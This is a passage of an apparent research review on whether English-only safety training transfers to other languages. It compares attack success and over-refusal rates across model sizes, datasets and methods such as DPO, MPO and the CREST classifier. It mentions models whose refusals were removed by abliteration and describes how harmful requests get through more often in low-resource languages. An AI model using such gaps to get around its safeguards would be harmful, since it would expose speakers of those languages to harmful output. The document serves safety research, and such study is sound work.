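The low grades could mean that the 8B model did harmless tasks in the wrong language or that it refused them. Either way, its low attack success rate would be weaker evidence that it had learned to recognize harmful requests in Slovenian or Latvian. The grades may also contain a copying error, because the 8B model's grades before training are identical in the correctness and fluency tables for the six lower-resource languages.

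Another test provides some evidence against a general breakdown. On RTP-LX, a set of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, English-only training lowered the 8B model's rate of harmful answers in the lower-resource languages from 15.7% to 0.4%. This agrees with the earlier finding that reductions in toxicity transfer well. But the researchers report this test only for the 8B model, and a model that refused everything would also do well on it.

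### Two models that differ in more than size

The two starting models had different histories. The paper describes the smaller one as an altered Llama 3.1 8B but links to NeuralDaredevil. According to Hugging Face's *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated*, this model went through another round of DPO after abliteration removed its refusals, to recover some of the performance lost in the process. It derives from a merge of nine fine-tuned versions of the older Llama 3 8B, according to Hugging Face's *Daredevil-8B* (2024).

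This may explain the language switching. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B answered in the language of the request at least 98.6% of the time in every RefusEU language. The altered model did so only 84% of the time in the lower-resource languages, even before the new safety training. So not every 8-billion-parameter model tends to switch languages.

Both models also had safety training before abliteration, so RefusEU tests how well English data restores refusals, not how well it teaches them from scratch. Abliteration was also less effective on the 8B model in German, where the altered model gave harmful answers to only 26% of harmful requests, compared with 75% in English, so some of its earlier safety behavior may have survived.

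The 70B model probably also received fewer weight updates. Both models went through the English data three times, but the researchers used twice as many machines for the 70B model. If each processor worked on its own examples, as is usual, the 8B model's weights changed after every 24 pairs and the 70B model's after every 48. That comes to about 360 updates for the 8B model and 180 for the 70B model.

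The large model learned to refuse in English, where its attack success rate fell to 0.05%, but it may have needed more updates before this behavior carried over to Slovenian. On the other hand, the harmful answers in the training data came from the same altered 70B model, so DPO lowered the probability of answers that the large model was likely to give. That should have made its training more effective, an advantage the 8B model didn't have.

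RefusEU is therefore good evidence that a large model doesn't automatically carry English refusals into other languages, but much weaker evidence that size itself makes transfer worse.

### Released models of different sizes

Comparisons of released models mostly favor the larger ones. The table gives attack success rates from RefusEU and from the MSafeTemp test of Neuwinger and colleagues:

| Smaller and larger model | Test | Smaller | Larger |
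|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | RefusEU, lower-resource languages | 18.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B | RefusEU, lower-resource languages | 16.6% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | MSafeTemp, HarmBench requests | 15.9% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B | MSafeTemp, HarmBench requests | 21.5% | 13.7% |
| Apertus 8B and 70B | MSafeTemp, translated HarmBench requests | 10.1% | 13.0% |

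The RefusEU paper gives two slightly different sets of results for the Llama models, and both show a large advantage for the 70B model. In the second set, the printed average for the 70B model in the lower-resource languages is 17.88%, but the six individual rates average 5.3%. The Qwen figures in the table above are also averages of the individual rates.

Model size mattered most outside the high-resource languages. In high-resource languages, the two Llama 3.1 models were almost equally safe, at 2.0% and 1.6%. For Qwen2.5, the gap between high-resource and other languages was about 11 points in the 7B model and 1 point in the 14B model.

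The Llama pair is more informative because Meta's safety tuning covered all six of RefusEU's high-resource languages but none of the lower-resource ones. Refusals in Slovenian or Latvian therefore probably come from transfer, and the larger model transferred refusals much better. But the safety data came from several languages, so this is not evidence about English-only training.

Meta's own 8B model had an attack success rate of 18.5% in the lower-resource languages, while the altered model's rate was 3.3% after RefusEU's training on fewer than 3,000 English pairs. The altered model's rate may be lower because the training and test requests came from the same process, with the same categories and styles. It may also be lower because a commercial developer trains its models to answer harmless requests too, which limits how readily they refuse. Both factors would make RefusEU's training look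 more effective than ordinary safety training, and the effect could differ between the two model sizes.

### Why Apertus is an exception

The 8B and 70B versions of Apertus both had an attack success rate of 8.5% on the original English requests, but the 70B model did worse on the translations. It also did worse on the translated WildGuardMix requests, at 14.2% compared with 10.5% for the 8B model, so the result does not depend on one set of requests.

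The type of harm gives a clue to the cause. On the translated HarmBench requests, the results were:

| Category | Apertus 8B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 8.8% | 24.9% |
| Chemical and biological harms | 7.3% | 18.2% |
| Other illegal activities | 6.3% | 9.1% |
| Misinformation | 25.1% | 11.6% |
| Harassment and bullying | 3.8% | 2.3% |

The larger model did worse mainly in technical fields, where a harmful answer requires skill. It was safer on requests for misleading articles, which almost any fluent model can write. This is consistent with size improving both refusals and the ability to give a harmful answer. But each category contains only 19 to 58 original requests, and the test doesn't show how many of the small model's technical answers were failed attempts.

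The larger model also refused fewer harmless prompts, 5.3% compared with 10.2% for the 8B model. In Croatian, it refused 2.1% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 21.5% of harmful requests, while the 8B model's rates were 10.5% and 11.2%. The 8B model may have done better on harmful Croatian requests because it refuses more readily in general, not because it recognizes harm better. In Hausa and Zulu, the two models had almost equal attack success rates.

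The order was reversed on the localized HarmBench requests, where the 70B model did better, with a rate of 6.0% compared with 12.2% for the 8B model. These prompts cover a different mix of harms, and local names may fit misinformation better than requests for computer code. On the localized WildGuardMix prompts, the larger model was again slightly worse, at 9.3% compared with 8.7%. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that having more parameters does not by itself remove the trade-off between answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

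### Models that accept images

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) compares different sizes of the same version of Alibaba's Qwen models that accept both images and text. Qwen2.5-VL's attack success rate fell from 54.79% at 3 billion parameters to 38.21% at 7 billion. In the newer Qwen3-VL, the 8-billion-parameter model was safer than the 2-billion-parameter one in every language tested.

Even so, the improvement was uneven, and the study warns that scaling may widen the gap between high-resource languages and the rest. For example, if a larger model reduces the rate of harmful answers from 50% to 20% in English and from 60% to 45% in another language, both rates improve, but the gap grows from 10 to 25 points. Claims of "better transfer" therefore need to specify whether they mean fewer harmful answers or a smaller gap with English.

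Comparing sizes within one version avoids some differences between generations of models. But these are released models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of English safety data from the effect of their other training. Some of the risk in this test is also in the images, so a model can look safe because it fails to understand an image.

### BLOOM at two sizes

Li and colleagues trained two sizes of BLOOM on English data to reduce toxicity. Unlike the RefusEU models, these had not been through abliteration, and both learned from the same English pairs. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over 17 languages, along with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less fluent:

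| Model | Toxic before | Toxic after | Reduction | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 86% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 71% | 19.1 | 21.6 |

The small model again improved more, but the two models were trained differently. Li and colleagues updated all of the small model's weights. For the larger model, they used QLoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, less than 2% of the total. They also let the larger models train for up to 20 passes through the data, instead of 5.

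Li and colleagues suspected that QLoRA caused the difference, so they trained the 1.7B model with it too. The model remained more toxic than it did after full training, so QLoRA accounts for at least part of the apparent effect of size. This test cannot establish whether QLoRA accounts for all of it, because they did not fully train the 7.1B model and they used the small model's training settings for the QLoRA run.

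Perplexity rose by 37% in the smaller BLOOM model and by 13% in the larger one, so the training changed the smaller model's writing more. The trade-off between toxicity and fluency seen in mGPT could explain the difference between the two BLOOM models. To compare sizes fairly, one would need to train both until they lost the same amount of fluency or reached the same toxicity in English.

At both sizes, as in mGPT, toxicity fell more in languages where the model was better at matching translated sentences with their English originals. The correlation was 0.59 for the 1.7B model and 0.66 for the 7.1B model. With only 17 languages, this difference is too small to show that the correlation gets stronger with size.

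### An experiment that varies only size

To isolate the effect of size, researchers could take at least three models of different sizes from one family, all pretrained on the same multilingual text and none with any safety training. They would train every model on the same English refusals, mixed with harmless requests and helpful answers to discourage the models from refusing everything. They would also use the same training method for every model, updating either all of its weights or the same share of them.

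Models of different sizes learn at different speeds, so it would be better to train each one until it reaches the same attack success rate and over-refusal rate in English than to give them all the same number of updates. Any remaining differences in other languages would then reflect how far the training carried over, rather than how well each model learned it in English.

For each test language, the researchers would train another copy of every model on the same number of examples in that language, preferably written by native speakers. They could then calculate the recovered share at each model size without the twelvefold difference in data that complicates RefusEU. The languages should include Polish, Slovenian and some with very little text, such as Hausa. Repeating each training run several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

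The scoring would have to separate harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant answers, and record the language of each answer. The researchers could also ask each model to state the goal of each request, as Nawal and colleagues did, and calculate the recovered share only for requests that models of every size understood. Harmless requests on similar topics would show whether a model had learned to recognize harm or only to refuse more often.

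If closer links between languages help safety training carry over, the recovered share on those shared requests should rise with model size. If larger models are only better at understanding and answering, that share should stay about the same while the attack success rate on all requests rises. Both effects could occur together. A larger model would then refuse a larger share of the requests it understood but still give more harmful answers in total.

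## How much does safety data in other languages add?

The improvement from adding safety data in other languages, such as Korean or Yoruba, is a rough measure of what English labels leave out. If English labels taught a model to refuse equally well in every language, the added data would change little. The measure is rough because adding languages usually also makes the training set larger, as it did in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*.

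A developer also needs to know which languages the data must cover. If training in some languages makes a model safer in others, the developer may not need labels in every language.

### Training in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues studied this question with the training part of MSafeTemp. They built it the same way as the test part but from different requests. They took 2,000 harmful English prompts from WildGuardMix and expanded them into many versions in 44 languages. They paired harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers. To preserve the models' other skills, they also mixed in general instruction data, which supplied 73.5% of the training signal. Harmless requests supplied 16% and harmful ones 10.5%.

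The models first learned to imitate these answers through supervised fine-tuning. The researchers then used DPO on pairs of each model's own answers, preferring a refusal over a harmful reply for harmful requests and a helpful answer over a refusal for harmless ones. If a model didn't refuse a harmless request on its own, the researchers instructed it to refuse.

By then the fine-tuned models hardly ever complied with harmful requests, so few of those requests produced a pair. For Apertus, 91% of the 58,272 pairs concerned harmless requests. The second stage therefore mostly taught the model when not to refuse.

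The table gives average results over the 60 languages of the HarmBench test, along with scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English:

| Model | Stage | Attack success rate | Over-refusal | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | As released | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0 |
| | After fine-tuning | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9 |
| | After DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5 |
| Apertus 8B | As released | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3 |
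| | After fine-tuning | 3.0% | 13.4% | 50.3 |
| | After DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | As released | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0 |
| | After fine-tuning | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6 |
| | After DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2 |

Fine-tuning removed most harmful answers but tripled Llama's over-refusal. DPO then undid nearly all of that increase. Apertus ended up better on both measures. Olmo became much safer, but it still refused about a fifth of the harmless prompts.

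These results don't depend on the released models' earlier safety training. The pretrained version of Apertus, which started without any safety training, ended with an attack success rate of 1.5%, almost the same as the released version's.

Llama's over-refusal in English hardly changed (6.4% at first, 6.4% after fine-tuning and 5.8% after DPO), so the extra refusals were in other languages. Many of them may have been partial or hedged. In a sample of answers, most of the increase disappeared when the researchers counted only complete refusals.

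The loss in mathematics, about 16 points for Llama, is harder to dismiss, but the safety data may not have caused it. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect the general instruction data, and some of their other runs support this. When they fine-tuned pretrained models on the safety data alone, Llama's GSM8K score barely changed (56.0 to 56.3) and Olmo's rose from 75.4 to 80.8, although Apertus's fell from 49.9 to 44.7. The released Llama may have become worse at mathematics because the new general data partly overwrote Meta's own training. If so, a developer who added the safety data to its usual training mix could avoid much of the loss.

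### Languages left out of the training

Sixteen of the 60 test languages never appeared in the safety data, including Basque, Georgian, Hausa, Urdu, Welsh and Zulu. This table compares attack success rates on translated requests in those 16 languages with rates in the 43 non-English languages that the training covered. "After" means after both stages.

| Model | Covered languages, before | Covered languages, after | Left-out languages, before | Left-out languages, after |
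|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |

Llama improved as much in languages left out of its safety data as in those included. Apertus and Olmo improved slightly less in the left-out languages, where harmful answers fell by almost 80%, compared with almost 90% in the included ones.

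This is strong evidence that not every language needs its own safety labels. It is consistent with the smaller experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which training aimed at safety neurons made Llama safer in Bengali without any Bengali data.

Some of the left-out languages have close relatives in the training data. Bosnian, for example, is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, and Galician to Portuguese. But the success rate of attacks on Llama also fell from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque, which has no known living relatives, and from 21.3% to 2.2% in Georgian, which is unrelated to any of the covered languages.

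The experiment doesn't show that English labels alone would have been enough, because every run used the same multilingual data, with no English-only run for comparison. Seeing the same kinds of requests in 44 languages may be what kept the models from tying refusal to the wording of any one language.

Hausa and Zulu were the main exceptions among the left-out languages. In Apertus, the attack success rate fell only from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa and from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu. In the other 14 left-out languages it averaged 1.4% after training, close to the 1.1% in covered languages. The rate fell much further in two African languages that the training covered, from 26.7% to 1.2% in Yoruba and from 13.9% to 1.4% in Swahili. For languages like these, direct coverage seems to matter, at least in this model.

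Including a language in the safety data can also cause problems. Apertus refused none of the harmless Yoruba prompts before training and 27.3% of them afterward, so part of its improvement in Yoruba came from refusing more prompts of every kind. Olmo became less safe in Amharic even though the training included Amharic: its attack success rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Perhaps Olmo could hardly write Amharic before training and learned to do so from the new data.

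Over-refusal may also increase a little more in the left-out languages. The average of Llama's published rates rose from 4.0% to 6.8% in those languages, and from 4.6% to 4.8% in the covered ones. Some of the published rates come from fewer than 30 usable answers, so this difference is uncertain.

### Translating the requests but not the answers

Safety data in a new language normally includes both requests and answers, but *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that needs only the requests. The model learns from English requests and answers through an ordinary method such as DPO. It also processes translations of each request, and the training penalizes it when its internal activations for the translations point in different directions. If the model represents a Swahili request the same way as the English one, it should also respond the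 same way.

To calculate the penalty, the researchers take the activations at the last token of the request, pass them through a small learned transformation and scale the result to length 1. This gives one vector, or list of numbers, per language. They then compute the singular values of the whole set, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. These measure how much of the set lies along each of several perpendicular directions. If the vectors for ten languages all point the same way, σ₁ is √10, or about 3.16, and the rest are 0. If they are all perpendicular to one another, every singular value is 1. The penalty is

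$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\sigma_1/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\sigma_j/\tau)}
$$

averaged over the requests. It is small when σ₁ is much larger than the others, and τ controls how sharply it responds to the difference. The full training loss is the usual one plus this penalty multiplied by a weight:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}
$$

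The team tried this on two released models in English and nine other languages. The table gives the share of answers to test requests that counted as safe, so here higher is better:

| Model | Training | English | Swahili | Pashto | Kurdish | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 93.3% | 6.1% | 21.1% | 12.2% | 59.6% |
| | DPO | 99.4% | 7.2% | 30.0% | 17.2% | 66.4% |
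| | DPO with penalty | 99.4% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 95.6% | 94.4% | 41.1% | 18.9% | 81.8% |
| | DPO | 95.0% | 90.9% | 48.7% | 16.6% | 81.5% |
| | DPO with penalty | 98.3% | 95.6% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 96.8% |

In the nine languages other than English, DPO alone gave Qwen about 18% of the improvement it made with the penalty, and gave Gemma none. That is far less transfer than RefusEU found with English-only DPO. The models' starting points may explain the difference. RefusEU restored refusals that abliteration had removed, while these models still had their original safety training. Whatever carried over easily from English had probably done so already, leaving failures that English labels don't fix.

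The gains with the penalty are large, but they may be less impressive than they look. The tests covered only harmful requests and multiple-choice knowledge questions, so they would not show whether a model had started refusing harmless requests in Swahili. It is also hard to believe that Qwen originally gave harmful answers to 94% of the Swahili requests, because it is weak in Swahili and some of its answers were probably irrelevant or confused.

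### Copying the English preference

Experience with an earlier method shows how much the scoring can matter. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, tried to make models prefer safe answers as strongly in other languages as in English. They measured this preference with the reward gap, the difference between the log-probabilities of a safe and an unsafe answer, each divided by the answer's length. In Llama 3.1 8B the gap averaged 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. For each pair of answers, their method reduces

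$$
\left(\beta \cdot \text{gap}_{\text{language}} - \text{gap}_{\text{English}}\right)^2
$$

where β is a scaling factor and the English gap comes from a frozen copy of the model. A second term keeps the model's activations for English requests close to what they were. The method needs no new human judgments, but it does need translated answers. The team had Google Translate put 100 English pairs into each of six languages.

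On MultiJail, Llama's average attack success rate fell from 31.9% to 6.0%, while DPO on the same pairs lowered it to 14.7%. In Swahili, the rate fell from 37.8% to 10.8%, while DPO left it at 37.1%. Using the English gap as the target was important to these results. When the researchers used the Bengali or Swahili gap instead, the average rate rose above the untrained model's.

Other teams have not seen the same benefit. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested the published MPO version of Llama on MultiJail, attacks in languages other than English succeeded 3.9% of the time, compared with 3.3% for ordinary Llama. In Bu and colleagues' comparison, MPO raised Qwen's average safety only from 59.6% to 65.5% and lowered Gemma's from 81.8% to 79.0%.

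Differences in scoring probably explain part of the disagreement on MultiJail. Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as failed only if the model gave a meaningful refusal, so an irrelevant answer counted as a success. Neuwinger and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model complied unsafely. By their measure, ordinary Llama had little room to improve. MPO may have turned many irrelevant answers into refusals, which would help a Swahili speaker understand the model but would not prevent much harm.

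### Harms specific to one culture

Both methods are meant to make a model treat a request in another language as it treats the English version. They can't teach it about a harm that the English labels don't cover, such as a local insult. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues studied whether such harms need their own training data.

Native speakers of eight languages were paid to write about 900 harmful prompts per language and to label each prompt "global" or "local". People anywhere would recognize a global harm, such as encouraging suicide, but recognizing a local harm requires knowledge of a culture or its history. One local prompt, in Filipino, assumes that the Badjao, an Indigenous group in the Philippines, should not receive an education. About a third of the 7,419 prompts were local, with the share ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

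The team worked with an early version of Aya 23 8B and six of the languages: English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. A language model rephrased 100 of the prompts in each language to produce more training examples, and two models answered them. GPT-4 then chose the better answer in each pair. In the main experiments, 15% of the training data was about safety and the rest was general.

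Supervised fine-tuning on the better answers reduced harmful output by 56.6%, and fine-tuning followed by DPO reduced it by 54.7%. The version with DPO was also more helpful, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to ordinary requests over the original model's 71% of the time.

Training on one kind of harm, local or global, also reduced the other. Examples of local harms alone cut harmful answers to global prompts by 77.8%, 11.6 points more than examples of global harms did. Global examples reduced local harms to a lesser extent.

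The training prompts were rephrasings of prompts from the same collection as the test, which may have made both kinds of training look more effective. Both kinds also used all six languages, so the study compares kinds of harm and doesn't show how well English labels alone would have handled local harms.

MSafeTemp provides newer evidence on the narrower question of whether models need to see each local name in training. After training, Apertus gave harmful answers to 0.1% of localized requests in the left-out languages, down from 13.7%, and Llama's rate fell from 10.5% to 1.3%. Neither model, therefore, needed to see every name. But the requests were adapted from English ones and involved familiar harms, so they don't test harms with no English counterpart, which make up part of the local category in Aakanksha and colleagues' collection.

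### Separate safety classifiers

Safety training may carry over between languages more easily in the separate classifiers that screen requests to a chatbot, because they only have to recognize harm, not write a refusal. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained such a classifier on 13 languages for use in 100.

They started from XLM-R, a model pretrained on text in 100 languages, and ran the same harmful prompts through it, translated into each language. They grouped the languages into eight clusters by how similar the resulting activations were, then chose one or two languages with plenty of data from each cluster. They trained on about 30,000 labeled English examples and their translations into the other 12 selected languages.

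Among classifiers trained on a single language, the one trained on Assamese had an average F1 score of 84.65 in Assamese, and the one trained on Hindi scored 83.91 in the same language. In Sindhi, the Hindi classifier scored 86.11, slightly higher than the 85.59 of the classifier trained on Sindhi. Training on the tested language instead of Hindi therefore added less than one point in Assamese and nothing in Sindhi.

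The choice of training language mattered more. Across 15 languages in the same cluster, training on Hindi gave an average score of 85.62, Kannada 84.84 and Sindhi 78.03. Distance between the training and test languages also had some effect. On six languages from that cluster, a classifier trained on Chinese scored 82.68 and one trained on Hindi scored 86.26. Training on both raised the score to 87.61.

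The Assamese training data was machine-translated. If those translations were worse than the Hindi ones, the Assamese classifier had a disadvantage in this comparison that native data would remove. The scores are also a weak measure of whether a classifier can tell harmful prompts from safe ones, because three of the six test collections contain only harmful prompts. A classifier that labeled everything unsafe would score 100 on those three.

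CREST did worse on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection that reflects local norms. Its larger version scored 56.79 and its smaller one 69.42, while DuoGuard, a rival about the size of the larger version, scored 76.60. Local data has helped other classifiers with culturally specific material. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, CultureGuard, whose builders adapted its training data to each culture, did better on non-English tests than classifiers trained on translated English data. The builders of LionGuard 2, a classifier for Singapore, found that simply translating training data made their classifier worse.
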